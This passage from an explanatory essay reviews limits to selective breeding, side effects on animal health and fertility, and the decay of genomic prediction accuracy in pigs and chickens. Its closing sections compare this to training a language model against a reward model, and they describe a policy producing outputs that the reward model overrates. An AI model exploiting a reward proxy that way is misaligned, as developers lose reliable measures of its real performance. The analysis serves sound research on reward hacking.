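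Hillis and colleagues saw a clear plateau in simulations with a ceiling of this kind. Without one, progress slowed but did not stop. The ceiling doesn't explain all of the genetic change, because in the simulations about a third of the loci that differed at generation 22 still differed at generation 61, compared with about 9% in the real mice.

Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (*Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, 2024) tried to get past the limit by crossing two of the selected lines at generation 68. The first hybrids ran further than the average of the parent lines. After nine more generations of selection, the hybrids had lost this advantage and had not broken the limit. By this time the heritability of running distance was close to zero in both parent lines, and the cross did not restore it.

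The remaining variation in running speed and running time had come to cancel out in its effect on distance. Distance is speed multiplied by time, and in the hybrid line the two had a genetic correlation of about −0.58. Alleles that made mice run faster tended to make them run for less time, so selection for distance had little effect on those alleles. This evidence comes from a single hybrid line. Hiramatsu and colleagues modeled their experiment on an earlier one on nest-building, in which Bult and Lynch crossed mouse lines at their selection limits and all four hybrid lines exceeded the limit under renewed selection. Bult and Lynch let the hybrids mate at random for three generations before selecting again, whereas Hiramatsu and colleagues started selecting much sooner.

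The diagnosis also depends on when heritability is measured. The lines of wheel-running mice stopped improving more than 40 generations before generation 68, when most of them still had additive variance. Someone who examined them only at generation 68 would find little heritability and might conclude that they had stopped improving because they ran out of variation.

A limit can also depend on the animals' living conditions. Groen Kennisnet describes quail that breeders selected for weight at four weeks. One line stopped responding around generation 25, then responded again when the birds got a better diet. Better food did not give them new alleles, so the line must still have had useful variation when it stopped responding.

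### What decides which limit comes first

Exhaustion is best supported in small closed populations under hard selection. Roberts's large line failed to respond to selection in either direction, and new alleles from other lines restored its progress. Other populations stopped responding while they still had heritable variation, which is evidence against exhaustion. Older evidence against it comes from a 1951 poultry study by Lerner and Dempster, which Careau and colleagues cite among the documented cases in which natural selection opposed the breeder.

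Population size affects how quickly variation disappears. Durand and colleagues compare several experiments and suggest that selection more often fixes alleles in smaller populations. The Virginia chickens, with an effective size of around 35, had fixed alternative alleles in many parts of the genome. In a maize population with an effective size of around 500, breeders more than tripled the number of ears per plant in 30 generations, and a search of the genome found no fixed alleles. Fruit flies with an effective size of around 230 also showed no sign of fixed favourable alleles after 600 generations of selection for faster development.

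A small population does not always run out of variation before it meets another limit. The late-flowering maize had very little variation and still met a fertility limit before using it up. The light Virginia chickens stopped responding to selection after 25 generations, while the heavy ones, from the same founders and under the same breeding scheme, were still responding after more than 50. How soon a line meets such a limit depends on how much further the trait can change before reproduction fails or more change becomes physically impossible.

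Other mouse experiments also show that strong selection need not steadily reduce additive variance. Careau and colleagues list studies in which it fell by 65 to 83%, stayed about the same, or rose by 99%. None of these populations had clearly reached a plateau when the researchers measured them, so the studies don't show what eventually stops the response to selection.

Large farmed populations have lost variation more slowly than Roberts's mice. Manech dairy sheep lost 13% of their variance in 30 years, but only about 3 percentage points of that came from rising relatedness. At that rate, rising relatedness alone would take nearly 700 years to halve the variance. This estimate covers one trait in one breed, and populations bred from fewer fathers would lose variation faster.

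Meat chickens also continued to improve in early growth over 65 generations, according to work by Eitan and Soller that Dudley cites. Eitan and Soller attribute this partly to changes in the birds' environment. Rationing the parent flocks' feed, like mating Roberts's heaviest mice early, lets breeders keep selecting for growth after the animals have become too heavy to breed well under ordinary conditions.

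## Why does selecting on one trait harm health and fertility?

Roberts's heaviest mice became too fat to breed, and farmers have to ration feed for the parents of meat chickens to keep them fertile. In both cases breeders selected for weight, and fertility fell because some of the genes that affect weight also affect fertility. How fast it falls depends on the genetic correlation between the two traits, and selection can change that correlation.

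### The size of the side effect

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for the correlated response in trait 2 when breeders select only on trait 1:

CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r_g × σ_P2

Here i is the selection intensity on trait 1, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities of traits 1 and 2, r_g is the genetic correlation between them, and σ_P2 is the standard deviation of the measured values of trait 2.

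Suppose that growth in the example flock, with its heritability of 0.4, has a genetic correlation of −0.3 with egg number, which has a heritability of 0.1. When the breeder keeps the fastest-growing fifth, egg number falls by 1.40 × 0.63 × 0.32 × 0.3, or 0.08 standard deviations per generation. A breeder could easily miss that in one generation, but it adds up to 0.8 standard deviations in ten if nothing else changes. The loss is also hard to reverse, because equally strict selection on egg number alone would raise it by only 0.14 standard deviations per generation. The gain is this small because it is proportional to the heritability of egg number, 0.1, whereas the loss is proportional to the square root of that heritability, 0.32.

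The breeder's ordinary records may not reveal the problem. The correlation between two traits as measured, r_P, mixes genetic and environmental causes:

r_P = h₁h₂r_g + e₁e₂r_E

Each e is the square root of 1 − h², and r_E is the correlation between the non-genetic influences on the two traits. If good conditions help hens both to grow and to lay, r_E might be 0.2. The measured correlation in the example is then −0.06 + 0.15, or about +0.09. The fast growers in this flock lay slightly more eggs than the slow growers, yet breeding from them lowers egg number in the next generation. Geneticists therefore must estimate r_g from relatives or from selected lines. Rauw and colleagues note that such estimates are seldom precise and differ between populations, because they depend on allele frequencies.

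### Shared genes and linked genes

A genetic correlation can come from pleiotropy, in which one gene affects two or more traits. Genes that affect appetite, for example, can affect both growth and obesity. Rauw and colleagues describe experiments on two lines of chickens, one selected for high weight at eight weeks and the other for low weight. Researchers could force-feed day-old chicks from the light line 150% more than they ate by choice, but they could not overfeed chicks from the heavy line, which seemed to eat until their gut was full. Damage to the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger, made light-line hens obese but had no such effect on heavy-line hens. The researchers concluded that selection for weight had already impaired the heavy birds' ability to feel full.

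A large appetite helps a chick reach market weight quickly but makes an adult hen obese if she can eat freely. In *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, Roberts suggests a similar explanation for fat mice. Fast early growth requires a high food intake, which does not fall enough when the growth of lean tissue slows.

Other side effects have more specific causes. Heavy-line hens produced more eggs than light-line hens, but 17.1% of their eggs were defective, for instance with two yolks or no shell, compared with 2.4% in the light line. This was mainly because ovulation was out of step with the formation of the rest of the egg. In turkeys, selection for muscle made the males so heavy that they injured the hens' backs when mating. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and kept selecting for weight.

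Selection for weight also reduced resistance to disease. During a natural outbreak of the bacterial infection erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys from a line selected for weight died, compared with 1.6% of an unselected line. When researchers infected birds with Newcastle disease virus, the death rates were 32.5% and 15.8%. In meat chickens, a commercial strain from 1991 had more than four times the mortality of a 1957 strain at 42 days, but the two came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

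Linkage can also correlate two traits, for example when an allele that raises growth lies close to another gene's allele that lowers fertility. Unlike a correlation caused by pleiotropy, this one lasts only until recombination separates the alleles.

### A limited budget of energy

Resource allocation theory offers a more general reason why productive animals should be less healthy. An animal has limited energy, so the energy it uses for growth or milk is not available for fighting infection, repairing tissue or breeding. This is a form of pleiotropy, because an allele that directs more energy to growth leaves less for other functions. Rauw and colleagues proposed the theory to explain the side effects of selection in chickens, pigs and dairy cows. According to *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield*, better feeding can raise an animal's fitness under this theory, but only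 until some resource runs short again.

The theory predicts a trade-off only under certain conditions. An animal that takes in energy E and spends a share s of it on production has (1 − s)E left for everything else. If animals differ only in s, those that produce more have less left over, but if they differ only in E, those that eat more have more for both production and everything else. Farm animals with plenty of feed might therefore escape the trade-off by eating more.

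Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021), in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection*, tested the theory against published experiments and breed comparisons and found little support for it. They compared the energy animals spend on maintenance, the processes that keep the body alive and in repair. In 10 of 21 comparisons, fast-growing and slow-growing animals did not differ. Fast-growing poultry spent less than slow-growing poultry in two thirds of cases, but fast-growing pigs spent more in all four. In all six additional comparisons, which involved breeding females, the more productive animals spent more on maintenance.

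Douhard and colleagues also examined selection for animals that need less feed. These animals generally put fewer resources into maintenance, but their survival and later reproduction did not consistently suffer. In two pig experiments, the efficient lines had larger litters. Rauw and colleagues cite a chicken experiment that fits this result, in which 2.0% of birds selected for efficient use of feed died, compared with 7.4% of those selected for weight.

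Productive animals can still face trade-offs. Douhard and colleagues accept that breeders often find negative genetic correlations between production and health. They suggest that time may be the scarce resource on farms with plenty of feed, since cows bred for high milk yield spend more of the day eating and less lying down. But their survey is evidence against using the energy budget alone to predict which traits will suffer.

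### How the correlation changes

The geneticist Douglas Falconer argued in 1960 that selection on two traits tends to make the genetic correlation between them more negative. Alleles that improve both traits reach fixation first, so the remaining variation is mainly at loci where alleles that improve one trait worsen the other.

Suppose 100 loci affect growth and fertility with equal strength, and all their alleles have a frequency of 0.5. At 60 loci, one allele improves both traits. At the other 40, each allele improves one trait and harms the other. The genetic correlation is (60 − 40)/100, or +0.2. If breeders select equally on both traits, the good alleles spread at the 60 loci, while at the other 40 each allele's benefit and harm cancel out, so frequencies don't change. Once the good alleles reach a frequency of 0.9, the 60 loci contribute 36% of their original variance, and the correlation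 is about −0.3. When those alleles are fixed, the correlation is −1. By then, the animals grow faster and are more fertile than their ancestors, but any further improvement in one trait harms the other.

Falconer's argument depends on selection for both traits. In this example, a breeder who selected only for growth would change allele frequencies equally fast at all 100 loci, and the correlation would stay at +0.2. But natural selection usually favours fertility even when the breeder ignores it. Misztal and colleagues suggest that genomic selection may strengthen harmful correlations because it changes the frequencies of alleles for highly heritable traits faster.

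Recombination weakens the part of a genetic correlation that comes from linkage. If two loci recombine in 10% of eggs and sperm, the association between their alleles loses 10% of its strength per generation and halves in about seven generations. At a recombination rate of 1%, halving takes 69 generations. A line's genetic correlations can therefore move towards the level that pleiotropy alone would produce, which may be better or worse for the breeder.

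Selection also changes the correlation among the animals it leaves as parents, before any allele is lost. Let X be the selected trait and Y another trait, both with a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the traits are normally distributed, Y can be written as

Y = ρX + ε

where ε is independent of X and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Selection on X lowers its variance to 1 − k, where k is the share removed, as in the Bulmer effect. The covariance of X and Y becomes ρ(1 − k), and the variance of Y becomes ρ²(1 − k) + 1 − ρ², which equals 1 − kρ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation among the survivors:

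ρ′ = ρ√(1 − k) / √(1 − kρ²)

When the breeder keeps the best fifth of the flock, k is 0.78, and a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.33. X predicts Y much less accurately among the chosen animals than in the whole flock, although the relation between the traits, Y = ρX + ε, has not changed.

The correlation between breeding values shrinks less, because selection on performance removes only a fraction k × h² of their variance. With a heritability of 0.4, a genetic correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.53 among the selected parents. It recovers to 0.57 in their offspring because Mendelian sampling renews half of the variation. A correlation of −0.6 moves towards zero by the same amount, so selection on one trait slightly weakens a harmful correlation.

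If X and Y are uncorrelated and the breeder selects on both, keeping the fifth of animals with the highest sum of the two, the traits become negatively correlated among the survivors, at about −0.64. Good alleles at different loci become negatively correlated in the same way in the Bulmer effect. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, review theoretical work and simulations that agree with these results. In 1991 Itoh proved that selection on several traits always changes their genetic correlation in the undesirable direction. McMillan and colleagues found that the change is smaller when the traits differ in heritability or economic weight.

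Because these processes can work against each other, breeders cannot calculate how a correlation will change over the long term. Hidalgo Moreno (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Parameters and Accuracy of Genomic Selection*, points out that they would need to know the effects of alleles at every locus, which nobody ever knows.

### A worsening trade-off in pigs

Hidalgo and colleagues tested whether the correlations had changed in a commercial line of pigs from Smithfield Premium Genetics. They had about 150,000 records for each of two growth traits and 21,000 to 23,000 for each of three fitness traits, all from 2009 to 2018. One fitness trait measured prolificacy and the other two measured litter survival. The company was selecting for faster growth, higher prolificacy and a higher value of the first survival trait, and it wanted to lower the second. The researchers divided the data into overlapping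 periods of three years, except the last, which covered four. They analysed each period twice, once with DNA data, which were available for 39,103 pigs, and once with family records alone.

The results for the first growth trait were as follows. Those for the second were similar.

| Estimate | With DNA, 2009–11 | With DNA, 2015–18 | Family records only, 2009–11 | Family records only, 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
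| Heritability of growth | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.325 | 0.237 |
| Genetic correlation with prolificacy | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
| Genetic correlation with first survival trait | −0.27 | −0.45 | −0.30 | −0.65 |
| Genetic correlation with second survival trait | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The heritability of growth fell by about half in the analysis that used DNA data, and by about a quarter in the one that didn't. Hidalgo and colleagues trust the first analysis more because the company chose parents partly by their DNA, and leaving out that information can bias the results. In both analyses, growth became more strongly opposed to prolificacy and to the first survival trait.

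A genetic correlation is the covariance of two traits' breeding values divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the analysis with DNA, the covariances stayed roughly stable, so the correlations strengthened mainly because the genetic variance shrank. If the covariance stayed the same and the variance of growth halved, a correlation of −0.31 would become −0.44 without any allele gaining a new harmful effect. The breeder would still be worse off, because the loss of fitness per unit of growth gained, which is the covariance divided by the variance of growth, would double. In the analysis without DNA, the covariances also became more negative.

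Although the traits became more strongly opposed, prolificacy and the first survival trait improved during the study because the company selected for them too. The second survival trait changed little. The study is therefore evidence that the trade-off became harder to manage, not that the pigs became less fertile. It covers one line with no unselected control, and genomic selection only took effect in about 2014, so the study cannot separate the effects of genomic selection from those of earlier selection or changes on the farms.

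Some genetic correlations between dairy traits had worsened before genomic selection began. Hidalgo and colleagues cite a study in which the genetic correlation between milk yield and length of productive life fell from 0.26 in 1981 to −0.08 in 1996. But farmers partly determine how long a cow stays in the herd, so a change in their practices could also change this correlation.

### Traits that breeders do not record

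Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, argue that genomic selection can improve fitness traits that breeders record widely while traits they seldom or never record get worse. They reason that when breeders selected mainly for production, fitness declined as a correlated response, but better management hid part of the loss. Breeders later added some fitness traits to their selection indices, which also helped. In their account, genomic selection now speeds up both progress in production and the harm to any trait the index leaves out, but management improves no faster than before.

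Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, give examples from meat chickens of how management hid losses in health and fertility. Companies added extra males when male survival was poor, used antibiotics when birds became more susceptible to disease, and changed incubator temperatures when too few eggs hatched. They cite work by Eitan and Soller reporting that all the companies had similar problems at the same time. This points to selection for growth as the cause, since chance losses of alleles would have affected each company's birds differently.

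Selection on a trait can only be as accurate as the information recorded about it. Misztal and Lourenco estimate about one fertility record for each performance record in cattle, one for every 15 in pigs and one for every 200 in laying hens, so they expect more problems in pigs and chickens. In an example with 1,000 sows per generation and 15 piglets per sow, they estimate gains per generation of 0.65 standard deviations for growth but only 0.02 for the number of piglets born dead.

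There is published evidence that genomic selection can help a fitness trait with good records. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* cites studies in which it sped up genetic improvement in dairy fertility. The evidence for the harmful side of the argument is weaker. Misztal and Lourenco describe all of the following as informal reports from industry:

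- lower survival of sows
- worse feet and legs in beef cattle
- short teats and more calf deaths in dairy cattle
- greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle
- lower disease resistance in several species

The report on heat has some independent support. Research from 2001 found a negative genetic correlation of about −0.4 between milk production and heat tolerance, which makes a decline in heat tolerance plausible but does not show that genomic selection sped it up. For the other reports, Misztal and Lourenco do not know whether the cause is pleiotropy or harmful recessive alleles, which would point to inbreeding instead.

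In two later simulations, the genetic correlation between production and fitness worsens because the researchers built that change in, so the simulations are not evidence that selection makes real correlations worse. In both Misztal and Gowane (2025), *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity*, and Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, an equation subtracts a multiple of each animal's breeding value for production from its fitness. The multiple grows as the population's production rises. In the first simulation, Misztal and Gowane set the equation so that the correlation would fall by about 0.1 per generation. Building in the change lets the researchers check whether a fast new method can recover values they already know. The 2025 version of the method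 estimated heritability to within 0.02, and the correlation to within 0.05 or 0.15, depending on which trait they used to predict the other.

Misztal and Gowane expect correlations between traits to change only slowly if the effects of genes simply add up. They think the fast changes reported in pigs may arise because a trait such as survival depends on different things as production rises. Their example is thinness in dairy cows. When cows gave less milk, fat cows often turned their feed into fat instead of milk, and thin cows stayed in the herd longer. Once yields rose, cows needed body fat for the months when they used more energy than they could eat, and the correlation between thinness and length of productive life changed from positive to negative.

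### Large changes with little harm

Genetic correlations do not worsen in every selected population. The American Society of Animal Science (ASAS, 2024) summarises work by Richter and colleagues on four production and health traits in a broiler population. Heritabilities fell there too, as genetic variance shrank and non-genetic variance grew, but the genetic correlations did not change much. The genetic covariances must therefore have shrunk roughly in proportion to the variances, unlike in the pigs. In another commercial broiler population, Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes*, found no overall decline in genetic variance during 23 years of selection on several traits.

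An experiment on fruit flies is stronger evidence that a large response to selection need not reduce fitness, because it compared selected flies directly with unselected ones. In *Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations*, Weber (1996) selected two populations for flight in a wind tunnel, breeding from the fastest 4.5% on average. Their mean apparent flying speed rose from about 2 to 170 cm per second over 100 generations and was still rising at the end, though more slowly. When the selected flies competed with controls in generations 50 and 85, they showed little or no loss of fitness.

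Flight speed may share fewer genes with fertility than body weight does, and laboratory flies do not face farm conditions. Weber's populations were also much larger than most of the populations in which breeders have seen fitness decline. Their effective size was between 500 and 1,000, compared with 15 to 20 in Roberts's original mouse lines and about 35 in the Virginia chickens. In small populations, inbreeding lowers fertility alongside any correlated response to selection, so some of the harm that breeders attribute to selecting for a trait may come from having too few parents.

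## What happens when breeders select on a learned prediction?

Most of the breeders described so far weighed or timed their animals and bred from the best performers. Livestock companies now choose many parents by predicting their performance from DNA, often before the animals have any records of their own. This practice, called genomic selection, is the closest breeding comes to training a language model on a reward model. In both cases, people fit a statistical model to a limited set of costly measurements, then use its scores to select among unmeasured candidates.

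### From DNA to a score

The breeder begins with a training population, a set of animals with both performance records and DNA data. A typical commercial test reads about 50,000 markers, places in the genome where animals of the same species often differ by one letter of DNA. Most markers don't affect the trait directly, but they help predict it because neighbouring parts of a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a variant at a marker tends to occur with particular variants of nearby genes.

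The breeder then estimates an effect for every marker. An animal's predicted breeding value, â, is a sum of these effects:

â = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + x_mβ_m

Each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of one allele that the animal carries at a marker, β is the estimated effect of each copy, and m is the number of markers. There are too few records to estimate thousands of separate effects precisely, so the usual methods shrink the estimates towards zero. This gives rare alleles little weight, because few recorded animals carry them.

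The breeder can use these marker effects to score young candidates from their DNA and breed from the highest scorers. Their offspring become the next candidates. The breeder can record traits in some of the new animals and refit the model, or keep using the old marker effects.

A prediction's accuracy, the r in R = i × r × σ_A, is the correlation between predicted and true breeding values. In the example flock, selection on own performance had an accuracy of 0.63 and gained 5.6 points. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues, 2022) simulated a population with the same heritability (0.4) and the same selected share (one fifth). When its predictions combined DNA with each candidate's own record, accuracy began at 0.83. An accuracy of 0.83 would raise the flock's first response to 7.3 points.

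Prediction is most useful when a candidate cannot show the trait. Bulls give no milk, so dairy breeders used to wait for their daughters' milk records. Suppose waiting gives an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation of six years, while a DNA test at birth gives an accuracy of 0.7 and a generation of 2.5 years. Yearly gain is proportional to accuracy divided by generation length, so the less accurate method improves the herd almost twice as fast. *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations* (Viana, da Silva and Lopes, 2025) reports that genomic selection has sped up improvement by 50 to 100% for most dairy traits.

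### Why the predictions get worse

If the breeder keeps using the old marker effects, accuracy falls with each generation, partly because of recombination. A marker right beside a gene stays associated with it for hundreds of generations, but the model also gives weight to markers much further away, because animals in the training population share long unbroken stretches of chromosome. Recombination breaks up those distant associations much sooner.

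The candidates also become more distant relatives of the training animals. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* (Wolc, Arango and colleagues, 2011) points out that genomic predictions use family relationships as well as associations between markers and genes. An animal gets on average only a sixteenth of its alleles from each great-great-grandparent, so family information quickly loses its value. *Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* reports a test with 295 training animals from a single generation. Predictions from pedigree alone worked for the next generation but had almost no predictive power after that. Predictions from markers still explained 4 to 10% of the variation in performance seven generations later.

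Allele frequencies change too. Under epistasis, an allele's effect depends on alleles at other loci, so its average effect changes as those alleles become more or less common. Wientjes and colleagues simulated epistasis and calculated two sets of breeding values for the same animals, one using the true average effects in their own generation and the other using those from three generations earlier. Under genomic selection, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.87, so even a model that had estimated the earlier effects perfectly would have become less accurate.

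Selection also uses up the variation that the model can predict before the variation that it can't. If the breeder keeps the top-scoring fifth of the flock, the chosen parents have similar scores, but the part of their breeding values that the model missed varies as much as before. Accuracy is a correlation, so it falls from 0.83 in the whole flock to 0.57 among the parents, according to the formula for ρ′ in the previous section. If the model predicts newly shuffled variation as well as the original variation, accuracy recovers to about 0.76 in the offspring.

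Refitting the model does not prevent this loss of accuracy. Wientjes and colleagues refitted their models every generation, and accuracy still fell, fastest in the first few generations. Over a longer period the loss becomes permanent, because alleles with well-estimated effects tend to reach fixation first, and the remaining variation is increasingly in alleles whose effects the model estimates badly.

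### Measured decay in pigs and chickens

Muir found in 2007 that the accuracy of genomic predictions fell much faster under strong selection than when parents were chosen at random. In one of the first simulations of genomic selection, by Meuwissen and colleagues in 2001, accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new records. However, parents were not selected in that simulation, and a few major genes controlled the trait.

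Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values*, measured how prediction accuracy decayed in pigs from Smithfield Premium Genetics, the company whose pigs showed a worsening trade-off between growth and fertility. They predicted breeding values for generations 5 to 9 using performance records from generations 1 to 4 only. True breeding values are unknown in real animals, so they estimated accuracy by comparing these predictions with later ones that used all the records.

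| | Growth, generation 5 | Growth, generation 9 | Prolificacy, generation 5 | Prolificacy, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Real difference per 10 points of predicted difference | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

At the same selection intensity and genetic variance, a breeder using the old model in generation 9 would make about 25% less progress in growth and about 50% less in prolificacy than in generation 5.

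The bottom row shows that the predictions also came to exaggerate the differences between pigs. If one pig's predicted prolificacy was 10 points above another's, the difference according to the full records was 6.3 points in generation 5 and only 2.1 in generation 9. A breeder still relying on the old model in generation 9 would have expected almost five times the improvement that selection could produce.

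These figures may overstate the decay, because the later generations came from parents that the company had already selected, which lowers measured accuracy. But they may also understate the decay that selecting on an outdated model would cause, because the researchers built the outdated models afterwards and the company never selected on them. Selecting on such a model for several generations would also spread any alleles whose effects it overestimated.

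Hidalgo Moreno's dissertation, which covers meat chickens over seven years, reports a different pattern. Accuracy fell by 40% on average between the training animals' offspring and grand-offspring, but by only another 4% in the following generation. A sharp drop followed by a much smaller one would be expected if records on close relatives supplied much of the initial accuracy.

### How much data slows the decay

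The pig model for growth lasted better than the one for prolificacy. Over the whole study, the company had about six times as many records for growth, which was also more heritable (0.21 against 0.06). Hollifield and colleagues argue that accuracy would hardly decay at all with enough data, because a closed population has a limited number of things to learn. Its animals inherit long pieces of chromosome from a small set of ancestors. The number of pieces that vary independently is roughly

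M_e = 4 × N_e × L

where N_e is the effective population size and L is the length of the genome in morgans. One morgan is a stretch in which one recombination happens per generation on average. With an effective size of 60 and a genome of 20 morgans, M_e is 4,800, close to the figure of about 5,000 that researchers have estimated for commercial pigs. Once a model has a good estimate for each piece, further records add little. A low effective size thus makes prediction easier, although it also reduces the total gain that selection can achieve.

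Comparing the two traits can't separate the effect of data from that of heritability, but it suggests that together they can outweigh the effect of selection, since the company selected directly for growth and only indirectly for the prolificacy trait. Results from Holstein dairy cattle, which have far more records, support the argument. Hollifield and colleagues cite a study of production traits in which the squared accuracy two generations after training was 90% of its value after one generation.

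Testing the causal genes themselves could also help. In a simulation in *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction*, one model lost accuracy more slowly when its data included causal variants that explained 80% of the genetic variance. Including variants that explained 5% did not change the rate of decline. For most traits, breeders know far too few of the causal genes to use this remedy.

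### Fifty generations of simulated selection

Wientjes and colleagues followed their simulated population for 50 generations, far longer than genomic selection has existed. Each generation had 1,000 animals, and the best 100 males and 100 females became parents. About 2,000 loci affected the trait at the start, and new mutations kept arising. They compared four ways of choosing parents and refitted the prediction models every generation, using records from the previous three. The table gives gains for a version in which the effects of genes added up and for one with dominance and epistasis, but accuracy and variance only for the first. Gains are in standard deviations of the original breeding values.

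| Basis for choosing parents | Initial accuracy | Gain, additive genes | Variance lost, additive genes | Gain, interacting genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own performance | 0.63 | 27.3 | 60% | 20.9 |
| Pedigree, with own record | 0.74 | 27.0 | 79% | 18.8 |
| DNA, without own record | 0.70 | 25.3 | 82% | 16.8 |
| DNA, with own record | 0.83 | 29.4 | 83% | 20.2 |

Genomic selection that included the candidates' own records made the fastest early progress and stayed ahead of pedigree selection throughout. Without those records, it fell behind pedigree selection, which used them. Selection on own performance started slowest, but when gene effects were additive, it had overtaken two of the three prediction methods by generation 50. When genes interacted, it also overtook the best method, genomic selection with own records, after about 45 generations.

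Selection on own performance caught up because it had kept more variation. It was less accurate, so it put less pressure on each allele, and it favoured whole families less strongly. The effective population size with additive genes was 138 under selection on own performance, 83 under genomic selection with own records, and 47 under pedigree selection.

The prediction methods also lost many more of the good alleles. In the second part of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues (2023) counted the loci where allele frequency had moved by at least 0.2 before fixation. Genomic and pedigree selection had fixed the worse allele at about five times as many of these loci as selection on own performance had.

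To find out why, the researchers ran further simulations with the same effective population sizes but no selection. Under pedigree selection with additive genes, the worse allele became fixed at 23.2% of the loci that varied at the start, compared with 22.0% under drift alone. Pedigree selection had therefore lost good alleles almost entirely by chance. Under genomic selection with own records, the figures were 21.4% and 15.5%, so drift could not explain the whole loss.

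The researchers attribute the excess to genetic hitchhiking. When a valuable allele spreads quickly, it carries nearby alleles with it, including harmful ones, before recombination can separate them. From one generation to the next, the correlation between an allele's own effect and its change in frequency was below 0.05. The change depended much more on which other alleles happened to be inherited with it.

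Prediction from old records also misses new mutations. A mutation that arises in a candidate is absent from the training data and leaves the markers around it unchanged, so breeders can learn its effect only from the performance of animals that carry it. After 50 generations, new mutations contributed the most variance under selection on the candidates' own performance and the least under genomic selection without records of that performance. Adding those records to genomic selection raised total gain by 16 to 20%, depending on how the genes acted.

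These results do not mean that breeders should go back to selecting on an animal's own performance. The simulation compared gains per generation, not per year, and genomic selection can make generations much shorter. Breeders also cannot record milk yield in bulls or meat quality in live animals. The simulated populations lost variation faster than real ones do, perhaps because their genome was only a third of the usual size. Commercial breeders also limit inbreeding in ways that the simulation left out.

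### Rare alleles

Genomic selection loses some alleles that could have produced large gains later. A rare favourable allele has the most room to spread, but it explains little of the present variation, so it gets little weight in the model. Jannink (2010), in *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection*, simulated a barley programme that began with 192 breeding lines. Selecting on predictions before measuring the plants, which he assumed would halve the length of a breeding cycle, greatly increased early gains. It also lost many favourable alleles, and progress stopped at a low level as genetic variance and prediction accuracy declined.

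Jannink tested giving extra weight to favourable marker alleles while they were rare, and concluded that this was important for keeping them. *Genomic selection strategies and their potential to maintain rare alleles* (Schrauf, Vandenplas and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a later simulation, which used the same simulated livestock as Wientjes and colleagues and predictions made without the animals' own records. Selecting the animals with the highest ordinary scores gave the largest gains at first, but a method that gave rare alleles extra weight, and reduced that weight over the 50 generations, overtook it between generations 20 and 24.

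None of the methods from Schrauf and colleagues made better use of new mutations than ordinary genomic selection. They also warn that many rare alleles in real animals are harmful, and their simulation did not include survival or fertility. A breeder who protected rare alleles because they seemed to improve growth might preserve some that damage health.

### What refitting costs and gains

Viana and colleagues simulated seven cycles of selection for feed efficiency in two chicken populations to test how much gain a breeder loses by never refitting the prediction model. In the standard programme, they measured a random fifth of the birds in each generation and refitted the model. Using only the original training data reduced the total gain by 8.9% in the population with strong associations between neighbouring alleles and by 55% in the one with weak associations. Refitting on half as many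 new birds reduced it by only 1.6%, so the model needed regular new data, but not much.

Old records eventually stop being useful. In the pigs, records from the last two or three generations gave almost the same accuracy as the full history. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* reports no benefit from adding the performance of relatives more than four generations away.

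Refitting makes the scores less stable, because new records on one animal slightly change the predictions for all the others. Misztal and colleagues describe a "crisis of confidence" among breeders who have seen top-ranked animals drop in the next evaluation. They recommend selecting groups of animals instead of a single one. Predictions made without DNA data are also unstable. In American Angus cattle, Hidalgo Moreno found that the largest change in any animal's score over a year was 1.59 genetic standard deviations with DNA data and 2.95 without.

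### How far the parallel with reward models goes

Breeding gives good reason to expect a reward model to become less reliable as developers train a policy against it. A learned proxy is most reliable on the population it was fitted to, and selection changes that population. In the pigs, outdated predictions ranked animals less accurately and exaggerated the differences between them, so a reward model might also overstate a policy's improvement. The rate of decay in livestock is a poor guide to reward models, however, because it depends partly on recombination and family relationships, which a policy's outputs do not have.

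The errors in genomic prediction also differ in kind from those in a reward model. They are statistical errors that come from having too few records and from associations that weaken over time. Animals do not search for these errors. A pig's DNA is a random draw from its parents' alleles, and its behavior can change its score only by changing the records. Selection on an outdated model can still spread an allele that the model overrates, but once every animal has two copies, the error adds the same amount to every score and no longer affects which animals the breeder chooses. A language model, by contrast, writes the text that the reward model scores, and it can keep producing new kinds of text that the reward model overrates.

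## Is training on a reward a form of selective breeding?

A breeder changes how common each kind of animal is in a flock, and training on a reward changes how likely a model is to produce each output. An equation that George Price published in 1970 describes both changes exactly. It assumes nothing about genes, parents or mating, so it applies to anything that comes in changing proportions. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict whether training will have the same results as breeding. That depends on how the proportions are changed, and developers do this by adjusting a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, which works differently from choosing parents.

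### The Price equation for a policy

Soubki and colleagues derive the equation by counting each prompt and its output as one member of a population. Let P be the probability of such a pair before a training step and P′ its probability afterwards. Each pair has a trait score s, which might be 1 if the output contains a joke and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score under the policy, so for jokes it is the share of outputs that contain one. The weight ω is the factor by which the step changes a pair's probability:

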